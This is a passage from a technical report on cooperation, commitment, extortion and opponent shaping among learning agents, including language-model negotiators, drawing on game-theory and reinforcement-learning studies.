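The same reasoning explains how a few conditional cooperators can spread through a population of defectors, if successful strategies multiply. But Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that it doesn't apply to two agents that learn by playing each other. They trained pairs of simple agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The agents could have learned several strategies that sustain cooperation, but they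 cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed so that defection had no advantage even in a single round. A designer may therefore have to build conditional cooperation into an agent, even when repetition makes it profitable.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports one agreement, in which both agents take 3. The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof, shows that many others are possible. If the agents are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that they could achieve together, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold it to.

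In the resource game, an agent can hold the other's payoff to zero by taking 12 units, which makes the resource worthless. Patient agents can therefore sustain almost any outcome in which both earn something, such as one taking 5 units every round and the other 1, for payoffs of 30 and 6. Taking 4 each forever, for payoffs of 16 each, is also an equilibrium. Even if their worst threat is a return to 4 each, patient agents can sustain any division of the joint payoff of 36 that gives both more than 16.

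The theorem shows that self-interested agents can cooperate, but not that they will, or on what terms. In its basic form, it also assumes that each agent sees everything the other has done. It describes pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other, but a company that deploys an agent controls only one side, so it needs a strategy that does well against many possible counterparts.

### Axelrod's tournaments

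The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for such a rule around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had each program play all the others. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its counterpart's previous move, earned the highest total score. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first.

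Tit-for-tat never outscores its counterpart, because it defects only after the counterpart has defected. It won the tournament on total score by earning a lot with other cooperative programs and losing little to the rest. With a different set of entrants, another program might have won.

### Tit-for-tat when defection has no label

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can see at once whether its counterpart defected. In most real tasks, cooperation and defection are long sequences of small actions, and no single action carries a label. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) for this situation. It works as follows:

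1. Two copies of the agent train together, and each receives the sum of both players' rewards. They learn a cooperative policy.
2. Two copies train again, and each receives only its own reward. In a game where selfishness pays, they learn to defect, and the agent keeps this policy as a punishment.
3. In the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. It compares each of its partner's moves with the move that the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
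4. If the moves differ, the agent simulates many continuations from each of them, with both sides cooperating afterwards. The partner's average gain from its actual move is its *debit*.
5. The agent adds up the debits and keeps cooperating until the total passes a threshold.
6. It then uses more simulations to find a number of turns, k, for which punishment would cost the partner more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.
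7. It plays the punishing policy for k turns, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the resource game without discounting, a partner gains 2.25 by deviating and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 2, so the agent would punish for two rounds with any α below about 1.78. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if there is no noise and punishment can be severe enough, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent is in its cooperative phase.

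They tested the method in a game called Coins, in which two players move around a small board and get 1 point for every coin they pick up. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that colour. The joint score is highest if both collect only coins of their own colour. They ran each pairing 1,000 times and compared amTFT with a version of grim trigger that defects forever after any move the cooperative policy would not have made.

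| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Selfish agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 32 |

Two selfish agents get 2 each. Compared with that score, the unconditional cooperator loses 58 to exploitation and amTFT loses 16. A selfish agent gets 32 against amTFT, far more than the 2 it gets against another selfish agent, but it could have scored 65 by cooperating. In a very long game, it could exploit amTFT again after each punishment, and Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time to prevent this.

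Grim trigger failed because there are many equally cooperative ways to walk across a board, and the agent treated any route except its own as a betrayal. It ended up defecting even against its own copy. This problem also matters outside games. amTFT avoids it by measuring how much a move gained the partner, so harmless differences don't accumulate and trigger punishment.

The researchers also trained a new selfish learner against each kind of agent in Coins. It learned to steal coins from the unconditional cooperator and from the selfish agent, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both sides then scored higher. The evidence from their second game, a version of Pong, is weaker. Two amTFT agents did almost as well as two cooperators, but in the full tournament results, a partner scored the same against amTFT whether it cooperated or defected. Training in Pong was also too unstable for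 the researchers to repeat the new-learner experiment.

### Twenty-five algorithms and 220 people

Coins and the Prisoner's Dilemma both have an obvious cooperative outcome. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) examined other kinds of conflict too. It compared 25 algorithms across the 144 types of game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The algorithms played one another in repeated games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in an evolving population.

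A generous form of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but poorly over the whole set of games. It ranked 11th by average payoff in the shortest games, 14th in the middle ones and 22nd in the longest. Fictitious play, the simple best-reply rule from the start of this report, ranked 2nd, 8th and 14th. Retaliation by a fixed formula seems to be a good defence in the game it was designed for but a mediocre strategy elsewhere, partly because it doesn't adapt to what the counterpart does.

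S++ was the only algorithm that ranked first or second on every measure at every length. Before play starts, it computes a set of simpler strategies, called experts. Some propose a Pareto-efficient compromise and punish a partner that departs from it, some propose a compromise without punishing, and one learns a best reply. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It discards any expert that could not reach that level, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

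S++ is not a cooperative agent as this report uses the term. In Chicken, it first tries to push its counterpart into the worse outcome and turns to fair strategies only when that fails. It cooperates with copies of itself and exploits weaker players. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for an agent that always begins with a fair offer than for a flexible rule that includes conditional cooperation.

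S++ had more trouble cooperating with people. In a first study with four games, S++ and a human partner reached mutual cooperation, which Crandall and colleagues defined as the Nash bargaining solution, in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either. The researchers then created S#, which adds *cheap talk*, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. S# announces plans based on the expert it is following and favours experts that fit its partner's proposals. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#.

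Two S# agents cooperated more consistently than either of those pairings. Once they had started cooperating they rarely stopped, and they usually did what they had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable number broke their word. S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than the human players, who sent more praise, so a pleasant tone does not explain its results. But messages of some kind seem necessary with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with them when it cannot talk.

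### Adjusting how much the other side counts

Instead of switching between cooperation and punishment, an agent can change how much weight it gives to the other side's payoff. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, developed a learner of this kind called SA-PGA, short for Socially-Aware Policy Gradient Ascent. It maximises

(1 − w) × its own payoff + w × the average payoff of all players,

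where w is between 0 and 1. If the agent earns more than the average, w rises. If it earns less, w falls, so a counterpart that takes advantage of it makes it more selfish.

SA-PGA starts out cooperative against a selfish learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma and ends up defecting. In this game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. SA-PGA also reaches an equilibrium in a game where the two players gain only by choosing the same action. So it protects itself in both games, although it loses some payoff while it adapts.

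SA-PGA behaves differently in a third type of game, in which no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the two learners settle on an outcome that gives each of them 4, although SA-PGA could get 5 by switching its action while the selfish agent kept to its own. Because both earn the same, nothing lowers w. SA-PGA gives way in the sense that the selfish agent plays a best reply and SA-PGA does not. But in the game's only equilibrium, both players randomise, and SA-PGA would get about 3.67 and the selfish agent 2.5. Both do better than that, so SA-PGA isn't being exploited.

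The method has two weaknesses. Two such learners reach stable cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma only if both weights stay above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues started them at 0.85, but an agent that starts lower might never cooperate with another such learner. The rule also responds to unequal payoffs rather than bad behaviour, so a buyer whose supplier earns more for legitimate reasons would become more selfish, just as if the supplier had cheated.

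### Learning the customs of an unknown population

All these methods assume that a willing counterpart will recognise cooperation. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail even when every agent is sensible. In the population it considers, each member earns almost as much as it could have by playing the best single action throughout, whatever its counterpart does. Any two members paired together also do about as well as they would at some Pareto-efficient equilibrium. A newcomer has to cooperate with a member whose preferences it doesn't know.

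These two properties don't guarantee success, because the members may rely on a private custom. For example, they might use their first k moves as a handshake to tell each other what they want. A newcomer that gets the handshake wrong looks like an impostor, so the member it is playing switches to protecting itself. With N actions per move, two players can produce N²ᵏ different opening sequences, which is more than a million when N = 2 and k = 10. In the worst case, the number of past games the newcomer must study grows exponentially with the length of the handshake.

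Loftin and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem. The newcomer imitates the population only until it has learned enough about its partner, then commits to a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the partner to continue on terms at least as good as before. Imitating for the whole game would take far more data. They proved a guarantee for the partner's payoff but not for the newcomer's, though they expect the newcomer would usually do well too.

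A supplier's agent that is willing to cooperate could still treat an honest buyer as a cheat because the buyer opened in an unfamiliar way. Companies that deploy negotiating agents therefore have a reason to favor public protocols.

### Mistakes that look like defection

A conditional cooperator may punish a counterpart that did nothing wrong, for example because a message arrived late or an agent misread an order. If there is a 1% chance per round that one of two grim-trigger agents mistakes cooperation for defection, their cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average and never returns.

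Tit-for-tat recovers better, but not fully. Suppose each agent in the resource game can take only 3 or 4. After one mistaken 4, two tit-for-tat agents alternate between taking 4 and taking 3, and in each round the one taking 4 earns 20 while the other earns 15. Another mistake can restore cooperation or leave both taking 4. If an agent is as likely to take 4 when it meant to take 3 as the reverse, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Each agent then averages 17.25, instead of the 18 it would earn if both always took 3.

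An agent can do better by forgiving some defections, but not too many. In this game, a counterpart gains 2 from a single deviation and loses 3 in the next round if the agent punishes it. If the agent forgives more than one defection in three, the counterpart gains on average by cheating. The designer of amTFT faces the same choice when setting its threshold, because a higher threshold tolerates more noise but also more cheating.

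Agents that negotiate with many partners at once can also go wrong by letting events in one relationship affect their behaviour in another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that this makes reciprocity harder to sustain and that more forgiveness is needed. For example, a purchasing agent would have this problem if it became tougher with every supplier after one of them cheated.

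### Actions that the other side cannot see

An agent also needs evidence of exploitation before it retaliates. In the resource game, an agent that knows its own take can work out the other's from the value of a unit. But if that value also varies with the weather or with demand, a drop from 6 to 4.5 could mean that the counterpart took 4.5 units or that conditions were bad. An agent that punishes every drop will therefore punish honest partners when conditions are bad, but never punishing drops lets dishonest partners take too much without consequence.

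Bargaining over private values has the same problem. In the sealed-bid game, a bid of 0.6 could come from an honest buyer with a value of 0.6 or from a strategic buyer with a value of 0.9. The seller can't tell which from one trade, but it can learn from many. A buyer that always bids two thirds of its value never bids above 0.67, while an honest buyer has less than a 1% chance of staying below that level in 12 independent trades. A conditional cooperator could therefore judge a long record of bids rather than each bid separately. However, a strategic buyer keeps its gains while that record builds up, and if it knows about the test, it can shade its bids less obviously.

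### One-off deals and new identities

When two agents meet only once, a conditional cooperator behaves just like an unconditional one, since it has no later round in which to stop cooperating. Trust between strangers may also be low at first. In one part of *CoopEval*, agents could see a partner's past behaviour, but there was none to see in the first round. In two of the games, the language models other than Google's Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners 50–100% of the time in that round.

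People take advantage of unconditional cooperation too. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time. Partners exchanged messages before every choice. Some participants played with other people, and others played with language-model agents that had a cooperative, selfish or "fair" persona. The fair agents balanced both sides' interests but put slightly more weight on their own. People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, which always cooperated, than with other people. They cooperated about as often with the fair agents as with other people.

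Participants in this experiment changed partners every round, so no single agent could retaliate. But each participant met the same type of agent ten times and could learn whether cheating that type was safe. If a company deploys thousands of identical agents, they similarly share a reputation, even if each deal is a one-off. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents did this occasionally. This is a correlation across three personas that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't justify building agents that break promises.

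Shared records can replace repeated meetings, but only if agents can't easily discard a bad record. If a cheat can register under a new name for free, it can earn 20.25 in every round from trusting strangers, while an honest agent earns 18. In the resource game, a fee of more than 2.25 for each new name would remove the advantage. Established agents could also take 4 units in each of their first two rounds with any newcomer and cooperate only after that. An agent that cheated in the third round and then changed its name would average 17.4 per round, less than it would earn by staying honest. However, each honest newcomer would lose 4 in earnings before anyone cooperated with it.

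## Can a best-reply agent be exploited too?

If a counterpart's behaviour is fixed and a best-reply agent predicts it correctly, no other rule can earn more. In the shared-resource game, the agent earns 20.25 against a counterpart that always takes 3 units and 16 against one that always takes 4. But the agent bases its choice on what it expects the counterpart to do, so a counterpart that can control that expectation can control what the agent chooses.

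If one agent commits to taking 6 units and the best-reply agent knows this, the best reply is (12 − 6)/2 = 3. They take 9 units in total, so each unit is worth 3. The committed agent earns 18 and the best-reply agent earns 9, which is 7 below its equilibrium payoff of 16. In the same game, the unconditional cooperator fell only 2.5 below the equilibrium payoff against a best-reply agent.

Committing to 6 units earns the most against a best-reply agent. If an agent commits to x, the best-reply agent takes (12 − x)/2, which leaves each unit worth (12 − x)/2. The committed agent therefore earns x(12 − x)/2, which is greatest at x = 6. The plan fails if the other agent has also committed to 6, because together they take 12 units and both earn 0.

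In the demand game, an agent could commit to demanding 90 of the 100. The best reply is to demand 10. This split is an equilibrium, so whether the best-reply agent loses anything to exploitation depends on the outcome used for comparison. It gets 40 less than it would from an equal split. A cooperative agent that insisted on 50 would get nothing instead of 10, but the committed agent would get nothing too.

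| Pair of agents | Resource game, committing to 6 | Demand game, committing to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Two best-reply agents | 16 and 16 | 50 and 50, if they settle on the equal split |
| One committed, one best-reply | 18 and 9 | 90 and 10 |
| Two committed agents | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Whether an agent gains by committing depends on how many of its counterparts have committed. Let q be the share that have, and suppose the rest play best replies. In the resource game, a committed agent averages 18(1 − q) and a best-reply agent averages 9q + 16(1 − q), so committing is better only if q is below 2/11, or about 18%. In the demand game, committing is better until q reaches 80%, when agents of both kinds average just 18 out of 100. Best-reply agents therefore seem more likely to meet committed counterparts when they divide a fixed sum than when they share a resource like this one.

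### What makes a commitment credible

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom. If one side visibly cannot change its terms, the other has to accept them or go without a deal. One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price.

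The buying agent from the machine-part example could do the same by signing a contract to forfeit 100 if it pays more than 205. Without the contract, it would pay up to 270. With it, any price above 205 leaves the buyer with a loss, so it would go to the rival instead. A supplier that understands this does best to sell at 205 and gain 5. The buyer gets a better result because the contract makes most of the possible deals worse for it.

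This works only if the buyer can't cancel the contract, the supplier learns about it before making its own commitment, and the supplier is able to change its behaviour in response. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) gives similar conditions for threats. The agent making a threat must communicate it and convince the other agent that it is willing to carry it out. The other agent must be able to understand that it would do better to comply.

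A commitment is easier to believe when the agent would have no reason to abandon it. In the demand game, 90 is the best reply to 10, so the committed agent has no reason to change its demand once the other gives in. In the resource game, an agent that expects its counterpart to take 3 would earn more by taking 4.5 than by taking 6, so the counterpart should doubt a commitment to take 6 unless something prevents the agent from breaking it. A company could publish its agent's code and give up the ability to change it during a negotiation, but merely saying that the code is fixed would prove little.

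A long record of play can substitute for a contract. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), a lecture on repeated games, considers one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. If the long-lived player takes its *Stackelberg action* (the action it would choose if it could commit first) in every round, the short-lived players eventually come to expect it and play best replies to it. As the long-lived player becomes more patient, its average payoff approaches what a binding commitment would give it. In the resource game, it could earn close to 18 per round this way.

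### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone tested two ways to lead a best-reply agent. Their best-reply agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. One version had no memory of earlier rounds, while the other remembered its own previous action. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged payoffs over the last 5,000. They repeated every pairing 100 times.

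The first strategy, *Bully*, works out the counterpart's best reply to each of its own actions. It then always plays the action that earns it the most given that reply. An agent that takes 6 in the resource game is a Bully.

The other strategy, *Godfather*, picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their *security levels*, the most each can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Godfather plays its half of the pair in the first round and continues as long as the counterpart plays the other half. If the counterpart deviates, Godfather holds the counterpart to its security level in the next round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat.

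The table gives the average payoff of each strategy against the learner that remembered its last action. In every game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

| Game | Lone defector and lone cooperator get | Another such learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 and 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 2 and 0 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |

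In Chicken, Bully always defects, and the learner gives in because that earns it 1.5 instead of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully gains nothing, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. In Assurance, where each player wants to match the other, Bully always cooperates and the learner follows. Both then earn more than two learners usually do when they play each other, so leading a best-reply agent doesn't necessarily mean exploiting it.

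Godfather depends on a counterpart that can learn from punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged only 1.38 against the learner without memory, which couldn't connect a punishment with the action that caused it. Littman and Stone point out that an agent may even benefit from convincing others that it is too simple to be worth threatening.

They did not run either strategy against itself, but they note that in Chicken two Bullies would both defect and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would cooperate and get 3 each. Godfather is therefore the safer choice against an unknown counterpart, although Bully earns more against a known best-reply learner.

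Godfather can sacrifice much of its own payoff when it punishes. In the resource game, it would have to take 12 units to hold its counterpart to zero, and would earn nothing itself. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for punishments that hurt the other player enough while reducing the punisher's payoff as little as possible, assuming that the other player responds with a best reply. In the resource game, an agent could punish by taking 8 units. Because a best-reply counterpart would then take only 2, the punisher would still earn 16, as much as at the equilibrium, while the counterpart would earn 4.

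### Extortion in repeated play

A best-reply agent that looks several rounds ahead can respond to rewards and threats, but this also makes it vulnerable to extortion. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Baumann's payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An extorting agent in this game cooperates with probability 5/7 if its counterpart cooperated in the last round, and defects if its counterpart defected.

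Cooperating lowers the counterpart's payoff by 1 in the current round, whatever the extorter does. It also creates a 5/7 chance that the extorter will cooperate in the next round, which would raise the counterpart's payoff by 3, so the expected gain is about 2.14. A patient counterpart's best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round. The counterpart then averages 2.14 and the extorter 3.29, whereas each would get 3 if both always cooperated.

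This rule is a *zero-determinant strategy*, which lets one player alone enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025, *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*). The extorter's long-run average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as the counterpart's, whatever the counterpart does. Changing only the 5/7 to 1 turns the rule into tit-for-tat, a reciprocal strategy that makes the two long-run averages equal.

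A best-reply agent that considers only the current round would defect against the extorter every time, and both would get 1. It can't be extorted, but it earns less than the agent that gives in.

### Agents that shape what others learn

In these examples, a person designed the leading agent's strategy. With *opponent shaping*, an agent instead learns during training how to steer what its counterpart learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the opponent-shaping method mentioned earlier.

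An ordinary, or *naive*, learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff, as if the other agent would stay the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to make one such adjustment, and it tries to influence that adjustment in its own favour. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and δ and η the sizes of their learning steps. The LOLA agent changes θ₁ by

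δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is naive learning. The second combines how much the counterpart's policy matters to the agent's payoff with how much the agent's policy alters the counterpart's next learning step.

In the resource game, the two policies are the amounts x and y. Each unit added to y lowers agent 1's payoff by x, and each unit added to x lowers by 1 the slope that agent 2 follows when it adjusts y. Multiplying these two negative effects gives +x, so the LOLA agent adds ηx to its ordinary slope of 12 − 2x − y and takes more than a naive learner would. With η = 0.5, it predicts that the other agent will move all the way to its best reply. Against a naive learner, it learns to be a Bully, taking 6 while the learner takes 3.

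Two LOLA agents with the same η each end up taking 4.8 and earning about 11.5, while two naive learners earn 16 each. Each LOLA agent keeps taking more because it expects the other to retreat. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traced LOLA's failures to this behavior. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped.

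LOLA does better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a policy can respond to the previous round. Foerster and colleagues used a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners lost an average of 1.98 per round, close to the 2 they would lose by always defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat.

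When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 per round and the naive learner lost 1.54. The naive learner still did better than it did against another naive learner, when it lost 1.99. Using a more sophisticated form of LOLA against a LOLA agent brought no advantage and left both agents worse off.

The difference between the games comes from how each agent can influence the other. In the resource game, where a policy is just an amount to take, an agent can make its counterpart take less only by taking more itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has to reward its counterpart's cooperation to get more of it. There, two shaping agents tend to reciprocate, while a single shaping agent can get better terms from a counterpart that only adapts.

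LOLA also originally required access to the counterpart's policy parameters, which a rival company is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues used Coins, the game from the previous section, to test agents that estimated these parameters from the counterpart's behaviour. About 60% of the coins these agents collected were their own colour, compared with around 80% for agents with direct access.

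### Opponent shaping with language models

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a simpler way to shape a learning counterpart. It uses an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. A naive learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that have a positive advantage for itself. In advantage alignment, the agent also considers the counterpart's advantage, weighted by how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. The agent learns to favour actions that help the counterpart if the interaction has gone well, and actions that hurt the counterpart if it has gone badly. Duque and colleagues proved that earlier shaping methods do this implicitly, but their version needs less computation.

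*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied advantage alignment to language models because training each model only on its own reward pushed average rewards down to the level of greedy play in every environment tested. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies advantage alignment to investment decisions and notes that the method can handle more than two agents and incomplete information.

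Shaping can also make language models better at exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. The naive copy updated after every 20-round episode. The shaping copy updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for influencing what the other copy learned. It steered its counterpart into exploitable behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and a zero-sum game, and it improved joint results in two games with more cooperative incentives. But the models chose single-word actions in small games, so the experiment is weak evidence about negotiation in ordinary language.

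One agent can shape another even if the other doesn't retrain during the interaction, because language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation (*in-context learning*). *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this with smaller sequence models in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind it was facing.

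The agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers told them whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its counterpart and move to a best reply within a single game.
2. The researchers stopped this agent from learning between games and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
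3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative over further training.

The best-reply agent's weakness therefore helped produce cooperation, because it gave other agents an incentive to learn something better than constant defection. This cooperation depended on both sides continuing to learn. A model deployed with fixed weights against a counterpart trained to exploit it would be in the same position as the agent in stage 2. Weis and colleagues tested only one game, so their suggestion that the same approach could work for large commercial models remains a hypothesis.

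### A rigid negotiator against nine language models

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025) found that a simple fixed strategy was enough to reveal weaknesses in commercial models. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents negotiate over how to divide items that each side valued differently. They compared nine language-model variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple hand-written strategies, including a rigid one called Tough.

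They treated the choice of negotiator as a game, called a *meta-game*, in which each player picks an agent to negotiate for it and receives what that agent earns. The researchers estimated the payoffs from simulated negotiations, found the equilibria and used repeated resampling to measure the uncertainty. They judged agents by total welfare, by whether either side would prefer the other's items, and by *regret*, the payoff a player gives up by not choosing the best available strategy.

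In the demand game, if everyone uses a best-reply agent and gets 50, a player could switch to always demanding 90 and get 90, so its regret is 40. If 80% of players demand 90 and the rest play best replies, both strategies average 18 and neither has any regret. A player that always demands 50 would get a deal only with the best-reply agents and average 10, so its regret would be 8. Demanding 90 can't take over completely because two agents that both do it get nothing.

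Smithline and colleagues found that Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and achieved the best balance of welfare and fairness. These models are all old now, so the ranking is probably a poor guide to current ones. Developers should still test a negotiating agent against stubborn counterparts as well as reasonable ones.

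The result doesn't show that the weaker models were best-reply agents. Conceding to a rigid counterpart can be a best reply or a mistake. Giving the models more strategic guidance reduced their blatant mistakes, which suggests that at least some of their losses came from poor play.

### Replying to one round or protecting a reputation

A best-reply agent can defend itself better if it considers how its reply will affect later rounds. Suppose its counterpart in the repeated resource game keeps taking 6. If the agent looks only at the current round, it takes 3 and earns 9 each round, and the counterpart has no reason to stop.

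An agent that looks ahead could resist by taking 4 instead. It then earns 8, only 1 less than from its best reply, but the counterpart's payoff falls from 18 to 12. If the counterpart backs down and takes 4 from then on, they each earn 16 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's extra 7 in every later round is worth 63 now, so one round of resistance is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 63 chance of working.

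Resistance works only against a counterpart that can change its behaviour. If the other agent has bound itself to taking 6, an agent that keeps taking 4 loses 1 every round without any later gain, so giving in is better. A forward-looking agent therefore has to estimate how likely the commitment is to be a bluff.

The agent also has to consider who else can see its choice. In the demand game, accepting 10 leaves it 10 better off than refusing. But future counterparts who see that it gave in may also demand 90. The agent would do better to refuse if that led even one later counterpart to demand 50 instead, since it would get 40 more from that deal, which exceeds the 10 it gave up.

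An agent that protects its reputation can look like a conditional cooperator, even though it cares only about its own payoff. It may reject an unfair offer now to get fairer ones later. But if it expects others to give in, it may try to build a reputation for taking 6 or demanding 90. The reputation result above assumes that only one side is long-lived. When both are, each may wait for the other to yield, and they can lose many rounds of payoffs before either does.

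## What happens when two cooperative agents disagree about what is fair?

Two cooperative agents can end up with nothing if they judge joint benefit by different standards and so favor different deals. Stastny and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement*.

### Three defensible outcomes in one game

Suppose two agents each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, without seeing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, both get 0.

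Both matching outcomes are efficient equilibria. An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs chooses Bach, and one that maximises the smaller payoff chooses Stravinsky. The Nash product is 4 at either concert, but the agents can raise it by letting chance decide. If they both go to Bach with probability p and both go to Stravinsky otherwise, agent 1 expects 2 + 2p and agent 2 expects 2 − p. The product is

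(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²,

which is greatest at p = 1/2. A shared coin toss is therefore the Nash bargaining solution. It is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because each agent expects 75% of the most it could get.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 and 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
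| Shared coin toss | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

In a symmetric version, where the payoffs are (3, 2) at one concert and (2, 3) at the other, the disagreement disappears. A coin toss gives each agent 2.5 on average, which is fair by every *impartial* standard. A standard is impartial if swapping the two agents' payoffs doesn't change how it ranks an outcome.

Impartiality can also settle some asymmetric games. If the two concerts were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no agent with an impartial standard would choose the second, because swapping the payoffs of the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both agents than (1, 11). With (4, 1) and (2, 2), impartiality rules out neither concert.

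### What happened when trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two, the repeated concert game and a new version of Coins, are bargaining problems.

In the new version, a "cooperation coin" rewards the agents only if both step onto it together, and one agent earns more from it than the other. A "disagreement coin" rewards only the agent of the same colour. The agents earn the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin together. To earn more equal amounts, the agent that benefits more from cooperation must sometimes let the other take a disagreement coin without retaliating.

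The researchers trained LOLA agents, which try to shape what their counterpart learns, and a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) that can aim to maximise any chosen welfare function. Some amTFT agents maximised the sum of payoffs. Others, called "inequity-averse", maximised that sum minus a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent payoffs.

They then compared self-play, where the agents had trained together, with cross-play, where they had trained separately. To avoid favouring one standard, they scored each pair by every standard in use and kept the highest score. A score of 0 meant a breakdown and 1 meant the best possible result by that standard.

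In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coins, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, cooperation was slightly lower in cross-play when both agents had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones.

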